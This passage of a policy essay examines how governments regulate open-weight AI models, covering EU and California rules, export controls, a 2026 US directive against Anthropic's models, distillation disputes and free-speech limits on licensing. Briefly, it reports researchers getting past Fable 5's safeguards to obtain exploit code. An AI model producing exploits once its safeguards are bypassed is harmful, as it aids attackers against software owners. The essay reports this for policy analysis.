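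The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack, whether or not the weights are public. gpt-oss-120b, trained with about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is below the threshold.

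Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall order could stop only the developer's own distribution and sales.

The EU's rules hardly apply to people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's tendency to refuse requests takes far less.

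California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 counts letting others copy or modify a model as a release, so it covers open weights, but developers don't need the state's permission to release them.

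China mainly regulates services. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Moonshot therefore must follow the measures for its Chinese chatbot, but they don't clearly cover uploading weights to a foreign website. The assessment is largely about forbidden content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model can't help a hacker.

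The US has a voluntary review under an executive order from June 2026. Developers can offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). An American developer could submit an open model before publishing it. But the framework doesn't restrict open models after release, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026). American companies have a reason to stay on good terms with the government, but a source familiar with the discussions told Axios that China "doesn't care about that".

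| Rules | Do they cover open weights? | Does the developer need approval to publish weights? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with lighter duties below the systemic-risk level | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | No |
| China's interim measures | They cover public services built on them | Not clearly |
| US voluntary review | Only before release, if the developer takes part | No |

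### Export law and published models

Export law covers software and technical information as well as goods, but American export rules exempt most software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exemption to free-speech values. Once an American company has published a dangerous model's weights, a Chinese laboratory can generally download them lawfully, just as it can read an American scientific paper.

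In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control weights directly, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies would have needed a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The framework didn't control open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

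The exemption for weaker closed models is reasonable, because guarding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But it would have let foreign developers reduce the number of models the American rule covered. If a Chinese company had published a model better than all but two American closed models, only those two could still have needed a licence. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

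Requiring a licence to export open weights would be much more drastic. Developers would have to check who was downloading them, and an article in Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access. The requirement would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of computer-security partners.

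At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company withdrew both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

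The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks gave the government's position, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

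Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed nothing special. It reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order took a model away from hundreds of millions of people to block help that attackers could get from other models, including a Chinese one.

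#### The reversal

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan. The government therefore gained lasting influence over a company without a new law or a published standard. Some European politicians called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI.

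#### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or code. The Harvard Law Review compares this to cloud computing, which the Commerce Department has treated as a service outside the export rules, and calls the directive's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

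The government could argue that giving a competitor access to a model is almost the same as handing it over, because the competitor can distil it. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but giving a foreigner that version in the United States doesn't count as an export under the rules.

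Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government. He thinks dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology, but he doubts this would justify blocking all foreign use unless Anthropic's filters were inadequate. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members didn't think existing law clearly covered it. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls.

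The legal position is almost reversed for open weights. Sending someone the weights is much more clearly a transfer of technology than answering their question, so the government has a stronger case for controlling them before publication. After publication, the exemption for published material probably applies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

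### Rules for hosts and users

Two kinds of business host open models. A library such as Hugging Face offers files for download, while an inference host runs a model on its own machines and sells access. A government can require both to remove particular models, and can require the inference host to check customers or watch for abuse.

A library needs to know which files are illegal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content, but reports achieve little against a general-purpose model that is legal. Governments can more easily ban models adapted for a particular crime. In 2025, for example, the British government introduced a bill to criminalise AI tools made to generate images of child sexual abuse. A library can remove such a tool without judging every model that somebody might misuse.

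Inference hosts are easier to regulate because they have paying customers and usually advertise the models they offer. In 2025 the Trump administration considered allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Nobody can fully guarantee how a large model will behave, so cautious hosts would probably have treated such a rule as a ban.

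Rules on use are simplest when the government is the customer, because it can write them into its contracts and staff policies. Several American states barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in 2025. But to apply such rules, a government has to know which AI models its products and services use. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

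Private companies would find it harder to comply with a ban on Chinese models, because many products are built on altered versions of them. The Composer 2 model in the programming tool Cursor is based on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, which it owns, that it had "substantially retrained" Alibaba's Qwen and ran it entirely on its own systems. A ban would need to specify how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American or Canadian one. If no amount were enough, a company might have to trace the origins of every model it bought.

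### The July push against Chinese models

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the argument in Washington over banning Chinese models. Four days later, according to Tom's Hardware, Axios reported that the administration was again considering a ban on cybersecurity grounds. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. American companies generally need a licence to export controlled goods or technology to anyone on that list.

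On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

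Officials were combining two complaints that call for different remedies. If a Chinese model is unsafe to use, the government needs to influence the American companies that run it. For example, the security firm CrowdStrike, cited in a Just Security article, found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. If the problem is that Moonshot copied Fable, the government needs to punish Moonshot or prevent it from copying again. Banning the use of Kimi K3 would deprive American companies of a cheap model without undoing the copying.

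#### What could be illegal about distillation

A general ban on distillation would be almost impossible to enforce. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) points out that anyone who can read a model's answers, including a legitimate customer, can turn them into training data, and that American companies distill their own models. He recommends sanctions against industrial-scale fraud, such as covert networks of accounts that get around a developer's restrictions. Such fraud is a better target because investigators can look for false identities and linked payments without proving how each answer affected a model's weights.

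Fedasiuk expects that stopping such fraud would slow Chinese developers but not stop them, because they also do serious research of their own. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports stronger measures, including a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and Entity List restrictions on the laboratories responsible. She argues that the delay would give American developers more time to make their models safe. But they could also use that time to make their models more powerful.

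Sanctions against Moonshot would affect its finances and suppliers more than the copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation. The main law Treasury uses for sanctions also bars controls on "informational materials", which might include model weights. Federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Sanctions could therefore stop an American company from paying Moonshot without settling whether it could legally download Moonshot's free files.

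#### What had happened by late November

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| General ban on Chinese open models | Not adopted |
| Liability for American hosts | Not adopted |
| Entity List restrictions over distillation | None by mid-October, and no punitive action reported by 20 November |
| Treasury sanctions over distillation | None by 20 November |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Not yet law in mid-November |
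| Federal guidance on preventing distillation | Proposed in a bipartisan bill in October |
| Promotion of American open models and publicity about Chinese risks | Under consideration in Congress in September |
| Public disclosure of companies' use of Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

The October bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The Star covered the bill to promote American models in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

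*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Washington was relying on tools narrower than a ban, such as limits on government purchases. Companies also acted on their own. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing parts of a conversation's history, which made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. A developer can make such a change much faster than Congress can pass a law, but it protects only that developer's models.

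The disclosure plan would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne reported that officials saw this as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Two Republican committee chairmen had already sent letters to Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker as part of an investigation. Public companies can't easily ignore such pressure, but customers may learn little from a notice that doesn't specify whether the model runs in China or on an American server.

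The administration had good economic reasons to hesitate. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. Some of the country's largest companies had also shown in the industry's open letter that they would oppose a broad restriction.

### Free speech and a licence to publish

An American rule requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. A challenger would start by arguing that software can be speech. In the best-known case, which began in the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional.

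Bernstein's victory is weaker support than people sometimes suggest. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the opinion isn't a binding precedent. The opinion also covered source code, which programmers read and use to exchange ideas, and left open whether code that only a machine can read is speech. But other appeals courts have since agreed that computer code can be speech.

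#### Whether weights express anything

The challenger would next have to show that weights deserve the same protection, which is harder because people can't learn an argument by reading a list of 20 billion numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that source code lets people express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly work as instructions for a machine.

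An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to First Amendment protection because they are models of human expression. The challenger could compare weights to a digital music file, which is also a list of numbers that people can't read directly. But somebody chose the song, while a model can produce millions of answers its developer never considered. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a model's answers are often not messages from one person to another, though it says some laws on weights or answers could still be unconstitutional.

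*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. It still treats restrictions on open release as a "prior restraint", a rule that stops publication in advance, and courts are especially suspicious of such rules. This is a problem for licensing, and Scher has no obvious reason to exaggerate it, since he works at MIRI, which supports far stricter controls on AI.

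#### What a lawful licence would need

Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the law targeted the program's function. The government could similarly argue that it was restricting a model's proven ability to help someone make a virus, whatever ideas the model expressed. This argument would be much weaker for a rule against all open models or all Chinese ones.

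The procedure matters too. In earlier cases about films and public events, the Supreme Court required clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build such protections into any licence anyway. A cautious law could include these:

- **A narrow scope.** The licence covers only models that exceed a published level of dangerous ability.
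- **A deadline.** If the agency doesn't decide within, say, 30 days, the developer may publish.
- **Written reasons.** The agency explains which test the model failed and what would change the decision.
- **A quick hearing.** The agency has to justify a refusal before a judge.

The June directive had none of these protections. It took effect at once, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A similar letter ordering a developer not to publish weights would be much easier to challenge than a statute with clear tests and deadlines.

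Laws that only require disclosure raise a related First Amendment question because they compel companies to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case. If courts rejected these requirements, regulators would lose some of their least restrictive options.

Defenders of a ban on Chinese models could cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision to uphold a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. The court relied on the government's concern that China could collect Americans' data. That reasoning applies to a chatbot run from Beijing but is a poor fit when an American runs downloaded weights on a computer that sends nothing to China.

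### Could anyone enforce a ban?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether it could be implemented. Suppose a company in Shanghai publishes a model with 32 billion weights and the United States bans it the next day. At 4 bits per weight, the file is 16 GB, which a home connection running at 100 megabits per second can download in about 21 minutes.

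The United States can order Hugging Face to remove the model, and Hugging Face would presumably obey. But by then somebody has put a copy on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, and people who download it send pieces to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. A short link is enough to find the file and check that nobody has altered it. The French developer Mistral released the weights of its first model this way in 2023.

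Police can sometimes see the internet addresses of people sharing a file, but many users hide theirs, and a person who copies the model from a friend's memory stick doesn't leave one. Prosecuting those who can be identified would be slow and unpopular. Between 2003 and 2008, the American record industry pursued about 35,000 people for sharing music, but file-sharing continued.

To find the model on a home computer, the police would need an informant, a search made for some other reason, or the power to inspect private computers. Such inspections would be very intrusive for a rule against possessing a file, and most of the people affected would probably be using the model for programming or homework.

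#### Why companies are different

A bank that used the same model would be much more likely to be caught. Its lawyers would ask whether the model was legal, its auditors could ask which models it used, and any employee could report it. A hosting service would also be easier to catch, because it has to tell customers what it sells and take their payments. If a ban carried a fine of even 1 per cent of revenue, most large companies would switch to another model.

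How much this matters depends on what the ban is for. Suppose 100,000 people and organisations would otherwise use the model, and the ban deters 99 per cent of them. The remaining 1,000 would be a small share of the market, so the ban would succeed if it was meant to stop American companies from depending on Chinese AI. If the fear is that one person will use the model to make a pandemic virus, that person may well be among the 1,000.

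Law would be partly effective against fraud and fake sexual images. Governments can shut down a website that sells altered photographs to thousands of customers, even if they can't find everyone who runs an image generator at home. That would prevent some harm, because many customers lack the skill or patience to set up the software themselves.

Before publication, a government can inspect a developer in its own territory, fine it or seek a court order against it. It has much less influence over a developer abroad, unless that developer wants customers, investors or chips that the government can withhold. A national licence would therefore work best on domestic developers and on foreign ones that depend on the country, which are also the companies most likely to obey it.

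## Who decides whether capable open models keep coming

Thousands of people can fine-tune a model like GLM-5.3, but only a few well-funded developers, most of them in China, could have trained it. The public gets each new version only if its developer decides to publish it. A government may be able to stop the next model from coming out even if it can't search home computers for old ones.

### The main publishers in 2026

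*How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, found that the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, with rare exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Meta and Amazon have since narrowed the gap, but in early December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American model.

| Publisher | Country | Recent open-weight models | Main business |
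|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 | Online retail and cloud computing |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Access to its own hosted models |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Hosted models, and AI agents for governments |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro, V4.1-Flash | Hosted models |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron | Accelerators |
| Meta | United States | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Advertising |
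| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Online retail and cloud computing |

### How much people rely on them

RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models' share of business use on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent by the summer of 2026. But OpenRouter makes it easy to compare prices, so it attracts people who are willing to use a cheap model. The figure also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

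Chinese models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. If they cost a third as much per token as the rest, 63 per cent of the tokens would account for only 36 per cent of the spending. OpenRouter customers can also change models in minutes, so a high share shows that Chinese models are popular but doesn't show that they would be hard to replace.

National projects are better evidence of reliance, because a government that has built on a model has more work to redo. The Sovereign AI Index lists 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are language models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article in the newsletter Consensus Drift by one of the index's creators, reports that 40 of the 50 disclose how they were made. Of those 40, 17 started from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and 4 did both, so 23 relied on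 somebody else's weights.

Those weights needn't be Chinese. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, notes that Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately use both American and Chinese base models. Rio de Janeiro's city government chose Alibaba's Qwen for the model it published in June, two days after the American order against Anthropic. Lawfare treats the timing as a response to the order, but the order can have affected only the announcement, since nobody can build a useful model in two days.

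### Why a company gives its model away

A developer can give its weights away and earn money from something else. Alibaba wants people who start with Qwen to rent its cloud servers. Sharma reports that the cloud division's AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 on its own servers, and revenue from this has reportedly tripled since the model's release. The K3 licence also requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, so the model isn't free for the companies most able to compete with Moonshot.

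Start-ups also release open models because a good one attracts investors and staff. A company with too few chips to serve every customer loses less by letting customers run the model on their own chips.

The Chinese state gains as well. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that China can't accumulate hardware as the United States does, so it publishes models and lets developers around the world improve them. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* adds that users abroad then pay for the computing. Open models may also help Chinese chipmakers. DeepSeek designed a number format for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers ran its latest model on their hardware the day it came out. RedMonk counts an $8 billion national investment fund among Beijing's subsidies for developers.

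None of these reasons is permanent. At a conference in 2025, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said of open models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon has since published Ergo, so a company's stated policy is a poor guide to what it will do a year later. But training costs keep rising, and open models bring in income only indirectly. A developer that is behind can use free weights to win customers from the leader, but it has more to lose by giving them away if it takes the lead.

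Some developers already seem to be retreating from open licensing. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. Alibaba published a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under an ordinary open-source licence but restricted commercial use of the version with 2.4 trillion weights.

Meta has been the least predictable. According to RedMonk, it published Llama 2 on the day it announced the model and Llama 3.1 after 96 days, but it never published the much larger Behemoth. It then reversed itself over Muse Spark in 2026. A company or ministry that planned around Meta's models would have had to change its plans several times.

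### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. It said it needed the time for safety evaluation, which it carried out with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The concern was hacking, and Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best models.

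Z.ai's delay was at the long end of normal for a Chinese developer, though the reason it gave was unusual. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, and Kimi K3's weights took 11 days. The delay alone therefore doesn't show that Z.ai has adopted the caution of its American rivals.

RedMonk thinks early delays in publishing weights were mostly for safety and recent ones are more likely commercial. A developer can sell exclusive access during the delay, and outsiders usually can't tell which motive mattered more. Outsiders could judge better if developers said beforehand what result would lead them to keep the weights private. Z.ai showed that a company can choose to wait, but it published after a fixed two weeks, so outsiders learned little about whether it would ever have kept the weights private.

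### Beijing's two aims

The Chinese government could stop the country's developers from releasing open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes from its inaction that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that countries should encourage open source, but Webster points out that in the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable. Some observers took Xi's support for open source as a firm commitment. Webster thinks Chinese leaders, who have long insisted on both development and security, haven't yet decided how to balance them for open models.

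He doubts that fear of dissidents would make Beijing cut off the supply of open models. Chinese internet platforms check users' identities and monitor what they post, so someone who used a private model to write propaganda would still have trouble spreading it. He thinks a threat to Chinese computer networks is more likely to make Beijing act.

Events since then fit his guess fairly well. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse of systems that can write and alter malicious software on their own. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls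 as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A successor to GLM-5.3 could plausibly fall under either rule, but GLM-5.3 itself would not, because the draft excludes technology that is already public.

The rest of the draft is milder. Companies could still export most AI technology freely, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the new procedure had not ended the supply of open models.

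Analysts mostly read the draft as a warning. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, saw a "potential shift" in Beijing's support for open weights. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models but is making clear that it can. That seems right, especially since Beijing had already been considering limits. According to CNAS (2026), the commerce ministry discussed restricting foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in early July, and the options went as far as barring public release. In *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily instead presented the draft as a way to protect security while staying open.

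#### One government, several publishers

Beijing's position matters so much because it can decide for several companies at once. Suppose five Chinese and three American developers could each publish a model with some dangerous skill, and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight hold back is 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 17 per cent. If Beijing forbids the five Chinese releases, only the three American decisions remain, and the chance that nobody publishes rises to 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51 per cent.

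The numbers are invented, but they show why one order from Beijing could do more than persuading any single company. Even with such an order, the model in this example is still released about half the time. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover all eight.

### Depending on a publisher or on a service

If a health ministry uses a closed American model to sort patients' letters, an order like the one in June can stop that work overnight. A ministry that runs Qwen on its own server can keep sorting them for as long as the server works, even if Alibaba stops publishing.

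The ministry loses the next version. An open model that is four months behind the best closed ones today will be sixteen months behind them in a year if nothing replaces it. That gap hardly matters for letters, but it matters a great deal if the ministry also uses the model to defend its network, because attackers may have a newer one.

Sharma thinks the real dependence lies here. She compares China's open models to the cheap network equipment Huawei sold to much of the world. The United States let some of that equipment into its rural networks and then decided to remove it. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for the removal, but the approved costs later reached $4.98 billion. Countries that build on Chinese models may likewise become tied to Chinese clouds, chips and training programmes.

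The comparison is a useful warning but overstates the present danger. Sharma herself calls the dependence shallow, since moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. A ministry that wants to change models has to fine-tune and test the new one, which may take months of staff time, but it doesn't have to replace physical infrastructure. It should keep its own data and tests in a form that works with any model, and occasionally try a second model to check that it can still switch.

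Further training can also improve old weights. According to eWeek, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to further training. A well-funded group that already had GLM-5.2 could have attempted something similar without Z.ai's permission. So a halt in new releases would slow the progress of open models but not stop it, for attackers as well as ministries.

The June order has made closed American services harder to sell abroad. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the policy expert Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. Many governments already wanted more independence. CNAS (2026) reported in April that delegates from over 100 countries had adopted a declaration in favour of AI sovereignty, or independence from foreign technology platforms. CFG's *Towards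 European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese models uncritically would only swap one dependency for another. That is true, but depending on Chinese open models would be less serious, because nobody can take back a model that Europeans have already downloaded.

A country that owns a model's weights can still face outside pressure over using the model. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day because of American pressure, not because of any problem with the weights.

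China's October draft could also make the two kinds of dependence more alike. It exempts foreigners' access to Chinese models through websites, apps and other hosted services, which is nearly the opposite of the American order. If Beijing later blocked the release of the best weights but still allowed these services, foreigners could use the newest Chinese models only on servers controlled by Chinese companies, which could cut them off.

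### Could anyone else supply the models?

#### Public money

A government or group of governments could pay to train capable open models. At the October 2026 price of renting an H100, the computing for Marin's 535-billion-weight model would cost about $5 million, and a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $190 million. Two runs of that size a year would cost $380 million, or $38 million each if ten countries split it. Staff, data and failed experiments could multiply the cost several times, but ten medium-sized rich countries could still afford it.

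Funding the project is probably easier than staffing and governing it. It would need to hire people whom AI companies pay extremely well, and keep them through changes of government. The consortium's members would also have to agree in advance on what to do if a model turned out to be dangerous. It would be reckless for them to promise to publish everything, but if every member had to consent, they might publish very little.

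In the United States, most proposals rely on companies. Hedlin wants the government to be a large customer for safer open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour for publishers of open models. Less legal risk would help, but publishers would still need money for training. Reflection AI raised $2 billion from private investors in 2025 to be an American answer to DeepSeek, according to State of AI's *Open Models Geopolitics*. Those investors will eventually want a return, so the company could face the same pressure to close its models as other developers.

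#### Open recipes and shared machines

Fully open projects such as OLMo and Marin offer better protection against a publisher changing its mind. If Marin stopped, another team could continue from its code, data and records. But that team, like Marin, would need someone to provide the chips.

Volunteers are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Covenant-72B, the largest model trained over the internet by March 2026, used about 0.5% as much computing as a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run. National supercomputing centres could pool far more, and the work on European public machines is a step towards that.

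Public models can be useful without matching the best ones. A model a year behind could still run a school's tutoring system or a ministry's translation service, and would give buyers a fallback. It would not satisfy people who want open models at the frontier, and I doubt any public project will satisfy them by 2028.

### Who should hold this power?

At present, a few company executives decide whether to publish capable open models, and officials in Beijing or Washington can overrule some of those executives. A hospital in Brazil had no say in whether two weeks was long enough, though it might use GLM-5.3 to repair its software, or lose its records to a criminal who used the model to break in.

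The company knows its model best, but it also needs to win customers. A government can consider harm to people who aren't customers, but it may withhold a model to gain an advantage in a trade dispute and claim safety as the reason. An international body would have a better claim to speak for the Brazilian hospital, but neither China nor the United States seems likely to give such a body a veto over its companies.

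At a minimum, whoever blocks a release should publish the reason and let outside experts repeat the test. This would expose some abuses. For example, if a government barred the export of a model's weights because the model was good at hacking, but let the company sell the same ability to foreigners online without checks, its safety argument would be hard to believe. In September 2026, China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They could use the dialogue to compare test results before a risky release, although this would still leave out other countries.

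Some people will distrust every available gatekeeper and prefer many publishers, even if that means more crime. That is reasonable for models that mostly help with fraud or ordinary hacking. But if a model could help start a pandemic, having many publishers would let the least careful one decide for everyone, which is much harder to defend than relying on an imperfect gatekeeper.

### What releases through 2028 would show

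The most informative event would be Beijing or a company withholding a model because of a dangerous skill, because researchers could then measure how long another developer took to publish weights with the same skill. A gap of a month would mean that the decision to publish gave very little control. If the gap were two years, that decision would have given a great deal of control, and defenders would have had far more time to prepare than they have now.

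Even without a refusal, the pattern of releases could show that the supply of open models is shrinking. Chinese developers might still call themselves open but begin waiting three months instead of two weeks to release models, or publish only small models and sell access to large ones. Researchers should record the reasons developers give for delays, and whether the delays are longer for models that do well on hacking tests. Longer delays for only those models would suggest caution, but if harmless models were delayed just as long, that would suggest the developers wanted to sell access first.

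Who publishes open models will also matter. If Amazon and Meta kept releasing strong models, or a public consortium got within a year of the best closed ones, no single government could end the supply. If the two companies stopped and the national projects in the Sovereign AI Index switched to Chinese base models, Beijing's next revision of its export rules would affect much of the world.
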